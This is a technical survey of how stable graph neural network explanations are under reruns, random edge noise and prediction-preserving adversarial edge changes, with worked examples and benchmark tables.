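# Fragility of local explanations for graph neural networks: small changes to the input and transfer to new graphs

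## How a graph neural network predicts and how its predictions are explained

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. For example, the nodes and edges can be atoms and chemical bonds in a molecule, or people and friendships in a social network. The model computes a list of numbers for each node, called its representation, by repeatedly combining the node's numbers with those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) lists disease diagnosis and the detection of people who spread fake news among the applications of GNNs.

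A GNN outputs a label without a reason for it, so researchers have built explainers, which take a GNN, a graph and a prediction and score the edges by their importance to that prediction. The output is usually a drawing of the graph with the few top-scoring edges in bold. A chemist may take those edges to be the part of the molecule behind a prediction of toxicity. The chemist can safely read them this way only if changing an unrelated bond leaves the same edges in bold. Similar molecules must also get similar explanations for this reading to be useful beyond the one molecule.

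GNNs are commonly used for node classification and graph classification. In node classification, the model labels individual nodes of a graph. In the citation network Cora, for example, it sorts 2,708 documents, connected by 5,429 citation links, into seven classes. In graph classification, the model gives one label to a whole graph, such as "causes mutations" for a molecule. It first pools the representations of all the nodes into one, for instance by averaging them.

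### A prediction, step by step

The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is a standard design and simple enough to follow by hand. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

$X$ holds the input features, one row per node, and $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ are weights the model learns in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and softmax turns each node's final scores into probabilities. The matrix $\hat{A}$ represents the graph. It has a non-zero entry for every pair of nodes that share an edge and for every node paired with itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. The non-zero entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ is $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d$ is the number of edges a node has, including the one to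 itself. Each multiplication by $\hat{A}$ moves information one step along the edges, so after two layers a node has information from nodes up to two steps away.

Suppose a graph has three nodes in a row, a–b–c, with a single feature that is 1 at c and 0 elsewhere. Let $W^{(0)} = 1$ and $W^{(1)} = (6, -6)$, which gives one score for "positive" and one for "negative". Node b has three edges, counting its self-loop, while a and c have two each, so the weights on a–b and b–c are both $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. The first layer multiplies the 1 at c by this weight and passes the result, 0.41, to b. The second layer multiplies by the weight again and passes 1/6, or about 0.17, to a. The scores at a are therefore 1 and −1, which softmax converts to a probability of 0.88 for "positive". The model labels a node positive when this probability exceeds one half, so it labels a positive.

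If we delete the edge b–c, nothing reaches a, both scores are 0, and the probability falls to 0.50. Node a then loses its positive label, although the deleted edge was not attached to it.

If we restore the edge b–c and instead attach a new node d with feature 0 to a, d has no information to pass on. But a now has three edges, so the weight on a–b drops from 0.41 to 0.33 and the probability drops from 0.88 to 0.84. This is a prediction-preserving change, meaning that the GNN still gives the altered graph the same label, but it does change the numbers that an explainer uses.

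### Kinds of explanation

An instance-level, or local, explanation explains one prediction on one graph, such as that node a is positive because of the edges a–b and b–c. A model-level explanation describes what the GNN responds to in general. XGNN, an early model-level method, trains a generator to build artificial graphs that maximize the score for a chosen class. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in their survey, *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, that such patterns may not exist in any real graph. Instance-level explanations consist of parts of the actual input, but people have to inspect them one at a time.

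Instance-level explanations can also be factual or counterfactual. *GNNX-BENCH* (Kosan, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of explainers, defines a factual explanation as the smallest subgraph that yields the same prediction as the whole graph. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the graph, typically the removal of edges, that yields a different prediction. In the four-node example, the edges a–b and b–c together are the factual explanation, and deleting either edge is a counterfactual.

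A subgraph can be a good factual explanation without being a counterfactual one. Suppose a molecule contains two nitro groups (each a nitrogen atom with two oxygens) and either one is enough for the GNN to predict "mutagenic". Each group alone is then a good factual explanation, but removing only one of them doesn't change the prediction. An explainer that reports the left-hand group on one run and the right-hand group on the next is correct both times by the factual standard.

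### GNNExplainer: a fresh optimisation for every graph

Testing every subgraph to find the best one is impractical, because a graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ subsets of edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) avoids this search by letting edges be partly present. For a node prediction, it works as follows.

1. Cut out the part of the graph within reach of the GNN's layers. Nothing outside it can affect the prediction.
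2. Give every edge in that part an adjustable number, and squash it into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting list of scores is the edge mask.
3. Multiply each edge by its score and run the GNN, whose own weights stay fixed, on the faded graph.
4. Compute a loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the GNN now gives to its original label, plus a penalty on the sum of the scores, plus a penalty on scores that hover in the middle instead of settling near 0 or 1.
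5. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss, and repeat for 100 to 300 rounds.
6. Drop the low-scoring edges and show the user what remains.

In the four-node example, the size penalty would push the score of a–d towards 0, because the model can make the same prediction without that edge. It would lower the scores of a–b and b–c less, because the prediction depends on those edges.

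The derivation that replaces whole subgraphs with fractional edges assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Ying and colleagues concede that this is not true for neural networks, and rely on the observation that the optimisation often ends in a local minimum that gives a good explanation. The mask also starts from random values, so two runs may end in different minima. An edge with a score of 0.4 is neither present nor absent, and Yuan and colleagues warn that such intermediate values can add meaning or noise that the original graph did not contain, a problem they call "introduced evidence".

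### PGExplainer: one network that scores edges in any graph

GNNExplainer is a per-graph explainer ("transductive" in the papers), so it runs a new optimisation for each molecule and reuses nothing from earlier ones. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) proposed PGExplainer in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. It is a trained explainer ("inductive" in the papers) that learns from many graphs and then scores the edges of new ones directly.

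The core of it is a small neural network, separate from the GNN. For an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$, this network takes the representations that the GNN has already computed for the two nodes and outputs one number, $\omega_{ij}$. When the task is to explain the label of a particular node, the network takes that node's representation too, since an edge may matter to one node and not to another. Training then goes through a random step. PGExplainer draws $\epsilon$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each edge and sets the edge's score to

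$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squashes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the scores come to a plain yes or no, and the formula keeps the whole thing smooth enough for gradient descent. The GNN runs on the sampled graph, and the loss compares its output with the original prediction. The crucial difference from GNNExplainer is what the gradient adjusts: the weights of the small network, which all edges in all training graphs share.

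PGExplainer explains a new graph in one pass over its edges. Luo and colleagues found it up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting the time to train PGExplainer. This speed is useful, but it isn't evidence that the scores on an unfamiliar graph are right.

### The shared recipe, and the methods outside it

For all their differences, the two methods fit one template, which Li and colleagues write as

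$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \ell\left(f(G_M), y\right) + \mathcal{C}(M)$$

$M$ is the edge mask, $G_M$ the graph with its edges scaled by the mask, $f$ the GNN and $y$ the label to explain. The first term is the prediction loss and the second is the penalty on the mask. Once the mask is final, the user gets the $k$ edges with the highest scores as the explanatory edges. Because the scores are dropped, the user can't tell an edge that barely made the top $k$ from one with a score of 0.99, or see which edges barely missed it. The user also has to choose $k$. In their synthetic tests, Ying and colleagues set the size of the explanation to that of the correct answer, which is unknown for real data.

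Other families of explainers do without an optimised mask:

- Gradient methods score a part of the input by how strongly the GNN's output reacts to a tiny change in it. They are fast, but the reaction can be close to zero where the output has levelled off, even for parts that matter.
- Decomposition methods start from the output score and share it out backwards, layer by layer, until every node, or every path through the graph, has its portion.
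- Surrogate methods vary the input around the case at hand, record the GNN's outputs, and fit a simpler model to them. PGM-Explainer fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which.
- Search methods try out actual subgraphs. SubgraphX prunes nodes step by step in a tree search and rates each candidate by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory of what a player adds to a team. This takes much more computation.

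All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they explain an already trained GNN. A self-explaining model instead selects its explanatory edges as a step in making the prediction. One example is GSAT, from *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022). One part of GSAT assigns each edge a probability of being kept and randomly keeps or drops it accordingly, and the other part predicts the label from the remaining graph. The two parts train together, with a penalty on how much information about the input reaches the predictor. Edges that the prediction needs end up with probabilities near 1, and those edges are the explanation. The advantage is that the explanation and the prediction come from the same procedure. However, GSAT cannot explain an existing model without changing it, because it has to train the predictor too, though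 it can start from an existing one.

### Test data with known answers

To check an explanation, researchers want a ground-truth explanation, the edges known to determine the label. They usually get one by adding a known motif to a synthetic graph. For BA-Shapes, Ying and colleagues attached 80 five-node "houses" (a square with a roof) to a random network of 300 nodes, then added random edges. The GNN must predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or in none, and a correct explanation consists of the edges of the house. Tree-Cycles similarly attaches six-node rings to a binary tree. For graph classification, Luo and colleagues built BA-2motifs, in which half the graphs contain a house and half a five-node ring.

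The correct explanation is harder to define for real molecules. The most popular dataset contains 4,337 molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a species of *Salmonella*. Many papers call it MUTAG, but Kosan and colleagues call it Mutagenicity and use MUTAG for a different set of 188 molecules. Chemists associate the mutations with carbon rings that carry an NO₂ or NH₂ group. Ying and colleagues counted it as a success that GNNExplainer highlighted the ring as well as the groups. Luo and colleagues noticed that the rings also occur in molecules that don't cause mutations, so they accepted only the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as ground truth and counted the highlighted rings as errors by GNNExplainer.

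In *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) introduced GraphXAI, a software library meant to make ground-truth explanations more reliable. They cut the large molecule set down to the 1,768 molecules whose labels match the presence or absence of chosen chemical groups. They also wrote ShapeGGen, a generator of artificial graphs that grows a small random network around each of many planted motifs, links these networks together, and labels every node by the number of motifs within one step of it. The ground truth for a node is the motif edges within the GNN's reach, plus any edges that connect the node to them. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024), a study of attacks on explainers, uses only ShapeGGen, partly because without ground truth one can compare explanations before and after a change but cannot tell which was right.

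The explainers did badly on the basic ShapeGGen dataset even when the input graphs were unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues scored each explainer by Jaccard similarity, the number of nodes that were both marked by the explainer and correct, divided by the number that were marked, correct or both. SubgraphX scored highest of eight methods, at 0.32. GNNExplainer scored 0.10, below the 0.15 for marking nodes at random.

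Even a planted answer only shows what determines the label in the dataset, and a GNN may reach the right label by some other route. An explainer that faithfully reports that route will then score poorly. Fidelity avoids this problem by testing the explanation against the model. One test keeps only the explanation and checks whether the prediction survives, and the other removes the explanation and checks whether the prediction fails. Yuan and colleagues ran both tests on BA-2motifs, with each explainer marking about 30 per cent of the graph. Keeping only PGExplainer's selection lowered the probability of the original label by 0.02, so the selection was sufficient for the prediction. But the model could easily do without it, since removing it lowered the probability by only 0.11, compared with 0.49 for removing a random selection.

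### Two expectations

Neither kind of score measures whether an explanation would stay the same on a slightly different graph. Yuan and colleagues expect an explanation to remain similar when a small change to the input leaves the prediction unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues also require the model's internal numbers to barely change, so that a different explanation cannot simply reflect a different computation. The example with node d would meet the looser condition but could well fail the stricter one.

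An explanation should also hold for similar graphs. Luo and colleagues built PGExplainer because they thought GNNExplainer could not meet this expectation, since each of its explanations is "painstakingly customized" for a single case. If an NO₂ group is the reason for one molecule's label, an explainer should also find it in other molecules where the GNN relies on it, including molecules the explainer was not trained on.

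## How much explanations change between runs and under random edge noise

To find out whether an explanation stays similar after a small change, researchers measure how much two sets of edges overlap. Suppose an explainer marks $k$ edges before the change and $k$ edges after it, and $s$ edges are in both sets. The share of changed edges is the fraction of the original explanatory edges missing from the new explanation:

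$$r = \frac{k-s}{k}$$

Jaccard similarity here divides the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either explanation. The two sets add up to $2k$ edges, but this counts the shared ones twice, so $2k-s$ different edges appear in either. Substituting $s = k(1-r)$ gives the relation between the two measures:

$$J = \frac{s}{2k-s} = \frac{k(1-r)}{2k-k(1-r)} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

If two explanations have five edges each and share three, $r$ is 2/5, or 40 per cent. Together they contain seven different edges, so $J$ is 3/7, or 0.43. $J$ is lower than the share of edges kept (60 per cent here), so it can make explanations look less stable than they are. For example, when $J$ is 0.5, only a third of the edges have changed.

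The conversion is exact for a single pair of explanations of equal size but only approximate for averages. For example, if one graph's explanation stays the same and another's changes completely, the average $r$ is 50 per cent and the average $J$ is 0.5, but converting that average $r$ gives a $J$ of 0.33. Converting an average $J$ gives too low a share of changed edges, unless every graph has the same $J$.

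Two explanations also overlap by chance, especially in small graphs. If an explainer picked $k$ of a graph's $m$ edges at random, two runs would share about $k^2/m$ edges, which gives a $J$ of about $k/(2m-k)$. With $k = 10$, this chance value is about 0.33 for a graph of 20 edges and 0.05 for a graph of 100. The same $J$ can therefore be poor for a small molecule and good for a dense social network.

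### The same graph and the same model, explained again

Explanations can change even when the graph and the GNN do not, because GNNExplainer's mask and PGExplainer's weights start from random values. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reports one of the first measurements, from five runs on Tree-Grid, a binary tree with three-by-three grids attached. The top six edges differed between runs by an average distance of 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer, where 0 means identical edges. The distances fell to 2.21 and 0.13 when the explainers were also trained to align embeddings (the GNN's internal representations). So at least part of the variation comes from how the explainers search, and a better search can reduce it.

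Kosan and colleagues made a broader comparison in GNNX-BENCH. They ran five explainers with three random seeds each, always on the same GNN and the same graphs, so the predictions could not change. Every explanation had ten edges. Besides GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, they tested:

- CF², a per-graph explainer that can mix factual and counterfactual goals, set here to factual only
- TAGExplainer, a trained explainer that learns partly without information about the GNN's task
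- RCExplainer, a trained explainer that works out decision regions for the classes and picks edges whose removal strongly affects the prediction

The table gives the range of $J$ over the three pairs of seeds. The chance values follow from the formula above and each dataset's average number of edges per graph.

| Dataset | Edges per graph | $J$ by chance | GNNExplainer | CF² | PGExplainer | TAGExplainer | RCExplainer |
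|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 16 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.81–0.87 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Mutag | 20 | 0.34 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.78–0.79 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.36–0.72 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Mutagenicity | 31 | 0.19 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.77 | 0.62–0.75 | 0.74–0.78 | 0.71–0.75 |
| NCI1 | 32 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.55–0.64 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.71–0.94 |
| Proteins | 73 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.35 | 0.38–0.51 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.85–0.91 |
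| IMDB-B | 97 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.19 | 0.32 | 0.67–0.76 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.70–0.75 |

Each graph in IMDB-B is a network of actors, with an edge between any two who appeared in the same film, and the GNN must tell action films from romances. When GNNExplainer runs twice on one of these graphs, at most about three of the ten edges in the first explanation should reappear in the second. About seven reappear on Mutag and about nine on AIDS, a set of small molecules labeled by their activity against HIV.

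Chance overlap explains only part of this difference between datasets. GNNExplainer gets about 64 per cent of the way from chance overlap to perfect overlap on AIDS, 35 per cent on Mutag and 13 per cent on IMDB-B. The high score on AIDS is also easier to reach than it looks, because any graph with ten edges or fewer scores 1 whatever the explainer does.

For a trained explainer, a new seed means a new training run. Keeping one trained copy of PGExplainer and switching off its random draw after training can avoid the variation in the table, but retraining it on Proteins gives explanations with a $J$ of only 0.38 to 0.51 relative to the old ones. Training on many graphs therefore does not guarantee repeatable results. On Mutag, PGExplainer varied more than GNNExplainer and far more than CF². RCExplainer was the most consistent overall, with $J$ mostly between 0.7 and 0.97.

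The explanations from different runs were about equally good. Kosan and colleagues found that the explanation alone gave the original prediction for nearly the same share of graphs in each run. They concluded that several explanations of similar quality exist and that no single one is complete. This also fits their finding that a GNN retrained without the explanatory edges often does nearly as well. In the example with two nitro groups, a user who sees only one run can't tell from it that the other group could also explain the prediction.

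### A measure on the whole list of scores

A newer benchmark gives a much more favorable impression of GNNExplainer's repeatability. In July 2026, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, compared eight explainers on node and edge tasks, using about two million explanations. They too explained the same prediction by the same GNN repeatedly, but they compared the full lists of edge scores instead of the top edges. They scale each list $s$ to length 1, written $\hat{s}$, and compute

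$$\text{stability} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2 \rVert_2}{2}$$

and then average over many pairs of runs. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99, depending on the task. GraphMask, which learns which edges the GNN can do without as information passes between nodes, scored between 0.80 and 0.89. Six others, all of which work backwards from the output by gradients or by sharing out the score, scored 1.00 because they involve no random step.

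GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 is consistent with the low values of $J$ in GNNX-BENCH. Suppose a graph has ten edges, and the first run gives five of them a score of 0.54 and the other five a score of 0.50. If the second run swaps the two groups, the stability is 0.96. But a user who sees only the top five edges gets two explanations with no edges in common, so $J$ is 0. Stability can also be fairly high when the scores are unrelated. It cannot fall below 0.29 for scores between 0 and 1, and two long lists of independent scores drawn uniformly from that range give about 0.65.

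This matters for the thresholds that Nerini and colleagues propose. They consider a stability of at least 0.95 suitable for regulatory reporting, but also warn that GNNExplainer's scores of 0.96 to 0.97 may be a problem for that use. The warning seems a better guide than the threshold if the report will show only the top edges. For the same reason, their advice to run GNNExplainer and GraphMask several times before relying on the scores is sensible.

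The benchmark shows that run-to-run variation is avoidable, and repeatability did not obviously reduce faithfulness to the model. Nerini and colleagues deleted edges in order of importance and counted how often this lowered the model's output faster than deleting them in random order. For node classification, the fraction was 0.87 for Integrated Gradients, a deterministic method, and 0.54 for GNNExplainer, where 0.5 is the nominal value for a random ranking. The comparison left out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and some other well-known explainers because it included only methods that had an open-source license, worked on every task and scored both edges and node features. A stability of 1.00 means only that the same input gives the same output, so the explanation from a method with no random step can still change a lot when one edge is added.

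### The same graph and a different model

Kosan and colleagues also kept the graph the same and changed the GNN. They explained the predictions of a graph convolutional network and three other designs, which differ mainly in how a node combines its neighbours' values. Then they computed $J$ between the explanations for the graph convolutional network and those for each of the other designs.

RCExplainer's overlap fell from 0.85–0.91 between seeds to 0.37–0.42 between model designs on Proteins, and from 0.70–0.75 to 0.26–0.33 on IMDB-B. This is not necessarily a fault in the explainer, since different models may use different edges and a faithful explainer should reflect that. The models may also predict different labels for the same graph. All four were 83 to 86 per cent accurate on IMDB-B, and the comparison was not limited to graphs on which their predictions matched.

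GNNExplainer's overlap hardly dropped between designs because it was already low between seeds. On Proteins, $J$ was 0.28 in both cases, and on IMDB-B it fell from 0.18–0.19 between seeds to 0.17 between designs. Kosan and colleagues attribute the low overlap between designs to their different ways of combining neighbours. For GNNExplainer, a simpler account is that its own randomness produces nearly all of the difference. If GNNExplainer picks different edges for two models, that is therefore little evidence that the models work differently.

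Retraining a GNN of the same design can have a similar effect. *GRAFT* (2026) measures this for global explanations, which list the node features a model uses in general, so the values are not comparable with those for edges. Between GNNs trained from different seeds, $J$ ranged from 0.11 to 1.00 across combinations of dataset and design. Anyone who regularly retrains a model should check whether its explanations change.

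### Random edges added to the graph

Kosan and colleagues tested the effect of noise by keeping the GNN fixed and adding edges between random pairs of unconnected nodes. They then explained the noisy graph and plotted $J$ against the number of added edges. Explainers that learn from many graphs were more stable than the per-graph explainers, GNNExplainer and CF². RCExplainer and PGExplainer were consistently among the most stable.

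Kosan and colleagues attribute this to per-graph explainers being unable to generalise to new data. But a per-graph explainer also runs a new optimisation on the noisy graph, and the table of seeds shows how much the explanation can change between optimisations even without noise. On IMDB-B, GNNExplainer's explanation loses about seven of its ten edges when only the seed changes. Unless its overlap under noise falls clearly below 0.18, there is no reason to attribute the change to the added edges. A trained explainer keeps its weights when the graph changes, so it does not have this extra source of variation.

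All explainers tended to do worse on the dense graphs of IMDB-B, even though each added edge is a much smaller change there, about 1 per cent of an average graph compared with 6 per cent of an average AIDS molecule. Kosan and colleagues suggest that this is because graphs with more edges have more possible explanations. Random explanations would also overlap much less in IMDB-B, so some of the difference would exist for them too.

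The test did not hold the prediction fixed. An added edge could change the predicted label, and the explanation should then change too, so some of the lost overlap may be justified. In chemical data, a random extra bond will often produce a molecule that cannot exist, so the test is more like corrupting the data than comparing two similar compounds.

Kosan and colleagues repeated the test with noise in the node features, altering 10 to 50 per cent of the nodes. GNNExplainer was again the least stable of the explainers they compared. Overlap fell further when they flipped edges with a method designed to attack GNNs.

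In an earlier paper, *Are Graph Neural Network Explainers Robust to Graph Noises?* (2022), Li, Verma and colleagues tested the explainers GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Gem on BA-Shapes, Tree-Cycles and Mutagenicity. They selected between 10 and 80 per cent of the nodes and added random edges among them. They chose either from all nodes or only from unimportant ones, meaning those outside the houses, rings or NO₂ and NH₂ groups that determine the label.

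When the noise could fall anywhere, both the GNN's accuracy and the quality of the explanations dropped. When it fell only on unimportant nodes, the explanations got worse with a similar trend, even though accuracy stayed about the same. The second result is better evidence of a weakness in the explainers, because the model still gave mostly correct answers. However, the prediction for each graph was not held fixed, and accuracy can stay steady while some predictions become wrong and others become right.

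The experiment also does not show how many explanatory edges changed. Li, Verma and colleagues measured fidelity and the share of the graph left out of the explanation. Fidelity depends partly on the model's output for the whole graph. Adding edges changes that output, so fidelity can drop even if the explainer marks the same edges as before.

The amount of noise is also uncertain, because the paper gives two conflicting descriptions of it. One is a 10 per cent chance of an edge between any two selected nodes, and the other is a number of edges equal to 10 per cent of the selected nodes. For a molecule of 30 atoms with half of them selected, the first would add about ten edges and the second one or two. Adding ten would be a drastic change, since a molecule in this dataset has about 31 bonds.

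More recently, *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, September 2026) extended noise tests to SubgraphX, the explainer based on tree search. The paper compared SubgraphX with its own explainer, which searches for subgraphs that resemble the explanations of altered copies of the graph. Verma and colleagues made the copies by random walks over the original and kept those most similar to it. They did not require the prediction to stay the same, so the label could change.

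Their explainer was more stable than SubgraphX on all three datasets under one similarity index. It was more stable on two under a second index, and SubgraphX did better on the third. The scores have no upper limit and depend on the index, so they show which explainer did better but not how many edges stayed in the explanations. They also give more weight to copies whose explanations have high fidelity and contain familiar patterns, so they don't measure stability alone.

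All the explainers in this comparison became more stable as the maximum explanation size grew from six edges to twelve. Verma and colleagues suggest that larger explanations capture features that are less sensitive to change. Chance may also contribute, because larger sets of edges overlap more even when they are random. In a graph of 20 edges, two random sets of six have a $J$ of about 0.18, and two random sets of twelve have a $J$ of about 0.43. Asking for more edges can therefore make explanations look more stable.

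### Counterfactual explanations under noise

A counterfactual explanation is a set of edits to a graph. Kosan and colleagues measured overlap between the whole edited graphs, which can overstate how similar the edits are. On Mutagenicity, RCExplainer typically deleted a single edge, and $J$ between seeds was 0.96 to 0.98. But if two runs delete different edges from a molecule with 31 bonds, the resulting graphs still share 29 of the 31 edges, which gives a $J$ of 0.94. $J$ can therefore be near 1 even when runs often delete different edges.

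Villia, Gouidis and colleagues (June 2026), in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, compared the counterfactual edits themselves. To add noise, they altered 4 per cent of the edges and slightly changed the features of 4 per cent of the nodes, usually one edge or one node. The noise had to leave the original prediction unchanged, so, unlike in GNNX-BENCH, a changed label cannot account for a changed explanation.

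The table shows the average $J$ between the edits before and after the noise for four of the explainers. DR-CFGNN comes from the same paper as these results. BBBP contains molecules labeled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, and the graphs in Twitter and Graph-SST5 are sentences labeled by sentiment.

| Dataset | CF² | RSGG-CE | GIST | DR-CFGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
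| BBBP | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Twitter | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Graph-SST5 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.80 |

These results confirm that explanations can change a lot even when the graph barely changes and the prediction stays the same, but they do not rank the explainers fairly. The measure keeps the best-matching pair of explanations, which favors DR-CFGNN over CF² because DR-CFGNN produces many candidates for each graph and CF² produces one. GIST makes about 30 edits on BA-2Motifs, where the average graph has 25 edges, so it is likely to repeat many of those edits after a small change to the graph.

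The average also covers only graphs for which the explainer found a counterfactual both before and after the noise. CF² found one for only about 1 per cent of the Twitter graphs before the noise, so its 0.33 there is based on very few graphs. Villia and colleagues separately counted how often an explainer that had succeeded before the noise still found a counterfactual with the same change of label afterwards. Explainers that did this well on synthetic graphs tended to do poorly on real ones, and vice versa. The exception was GCFExplainer, which searches for counterfactuals that apply to many graphs at once. It also had a high $J$, between 0.90 and 0.98, but needed about 17 edits per graph on BBBP, compared with three for DR-CFGNN.

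RSGG-CE is an exception to the earlier finding that trained explainers are more stable. It learns from many graphs, yet its $J$ was below 0.07 on every dataset, far lower than CF²'s. Even after training, it samples edges from its learned probabilities, so much of the change may be run-to-run variation rather than an effect of the noise. Learning from many graphs seems to improve stability only if the explainer then applies what it learned without further random sampling.

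## Edge changes chosen to alter the explanation but not the prediction

Tests with random edges measure how an explanation holds up under typical noise. Anyone who relies on an explanation may also need to know the worst case: whether any small change that preserves the prediction would make the explanation highlight different edges. Random tests are bad at finding such a change because even a molecule with 30 atoms has 435 pairs of atoms, and only a few of them may matter. Two papers from 2024 therefore describe direct searches for damaging changes. Researchers call such a search an attack, but the result matters even when nobody has a motive to cheat, because real data can contain the same change by accident.

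Li and colleagues give an example in which someone has a motive to alter the explanation. A GNN flags an account on a social network as malicious, and a sensible explanation would be the account's links to other malicious accounts. The owner then adds links to ordinary users. If the GNN still flags the account but the explainer now marks the new links, an investigator may suspect the ordinary users.

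### The search as an optimisation problem

Let $E$ be the edges of the original graph $G$ and $E_S$ its $k$ explanatory edges. A tilde marks the same things after the attack. Li and colleagues look for the altered graph that solves

$$\max_{\tilde{E}} \; |E_S \setminus \tilde{E}_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_S \subseteq \tilde{E}, \quad |E \,\triangle\, \tilde{E}| \le \xi, \quad \Lambda(G, \tilde{G}) < \tau, \quad f(\tilde{G}) = y$$

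The quantity to maximise is the number of original explanatory edges missing from the new explanation. Dividing it by $k$ gives the share of changed edges. The four constraints are:

- The explanatory edges stay in the graph. Otherwise the attack could simply delete them.
- The attack adds and removes at most $\xi$ edges in total, which is the perturbation budget.
- The number of edges per node has nearly the same distribution before and after. To check this, Li and colleagues fit a power law (a curve on which nodes with many edges are rare) to each graph separately and to both together. The statistic $\Lambda$ is close to 0 when the joint fit is as good as the separate ones, and the threshold $\tau$ is a strict 0.000157.
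- The GNN still predicts the correct label $y$.

The degree test does not make a change realistic, since a chemically impossible bond could still pass it.

The attacker in this set-up sees the explanatory edges but not their scores, and knows the explainer's loss but not its weights or training details. The attacker must also be able to run the explainer on altered graphs.

Li and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known fast method solves every case exactly. Exhaustive search can still be feasible when only a few changes are allowed. A molecule with 30 atoms has about 92,000 possible pairs of changes that leave five explanatory edges alone, and a fast trained explainer could check them all. The two attacks in the paper are approximate, so their results are a lower bound on how much an explanation can change.

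### How the two attacks choose edges

Both attacks use the explainer's loss, which is low when the masked graph supports the prediction well. The loss-based attack fixes the scores of the explanatory edges at 0.7 and learns scores for the other existing edges that make the loss as low as possible. The highest-scoring of these other edges help the prediction most, so they become candidates for deletion. The attack also learns scores for edges that don't exist yet, this time to make the loss as high as possible. The highest-scoring of these would harm the prediction most, so they become candidates for addition.

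This is only an indirect way to push the explanatory edges down the ranking. The deduction-based attack instead estimates what scores they will end up with. An explainer such as GNNExplainer raises an edge's score when this lowers the loss, so Li and colleagues approximate the sum of the final scores by

$$\lVert M_{E_S} \rVert_1 \approx \frac{r}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( \mathcal{L}\big|_{M_{E_S}=0} - \mathcal{L}\big|_{M_{E_S}=\beta_i} \right)$$

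where $r$ is the explainer's learning rate and the $\beta_i$ are trial scores, by default 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The formula compares the loss when all explanatory edges are switched off with the loss when they are almost fully on. If the loss falls a lot, the edges are useful and will get high scores. The attack deletes other edges that make the explanatory edges more useful in this sense, and adds edges that make them less useful.

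The path a–b–c from the first section shows how an added edge can change the explanation but not the prediction. Node a is positive because information from c reaches it through a–b and b–c. Adding an edge between a and c gives that information a direct route. The probability of "positive" rises from 0.88 to 0.98, so the label stays the same, but a–c is now enough for the prediction on its own. An explainer that penalizes larger explanations may therefore drop both original edges.

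The formula is a heuristic that assumes all explanatory edges rise together and replaces the explainer's many small training steps with a smooth path.

Both attacks end with the same steps. With a budget of two edge changes, they build three altered graphs: one with two deletions, one with two additions, and one with one of each. They discard any graph that fails the degree test or changes the predicted label, run the explainer on the rest, and keep the graph whose explanation changed most. On a laptop, an attack took about four seconds for a molecule and at least two minutes for a large product network.

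### Results for seven explainers

Li and colleagues attacked GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and the self-explaining model GSAT, using 40 to 160 correct predictions per dataset. They also tested the altered graphs on four explainers that the attacks did not target: CAM (which divides the output score among nodes), SA (a gradient method), GraphSVX (a surrogate method) and Gem (which uses a trained model to generate explanations).

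The table shows the average percentage of changed edges, first for random changes and then for the deduction-based attack, both under the same constraints. For GNNExplainer, it also shows how much the explanation changed when the explainer ran again on the unaltered graph.

| | BA-Shapes | BA-Community | Tree-Cycles | OGBN-Products | MUTAG | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (edges) | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
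| Explanatory edges | 6 | 28 | 6 | 25 | 5 | 10 |
| GNNExplainer, rerun only | 3 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 18 |
| GNNExplainer | 5 → 20 | 17 → 30 | 23 → 64 | 21 → 42 | 35 → 65 | 33 → 48 |
| PGExplainer | 17 → 42 | 11 → 25 | 5 → 48 | 8 → 36 | 45 → 65 | 30 → 43 |
| GSAT | 34 → 51 | 14 → 46 | 9 → 48 | 12 → 32 | 26 → 70 | 27 → 57 |
| CAM | 11 → 25 | 23 → 52 | 18 → 44 | 3 → 35 | 18 → 38 | 17 → 36 |
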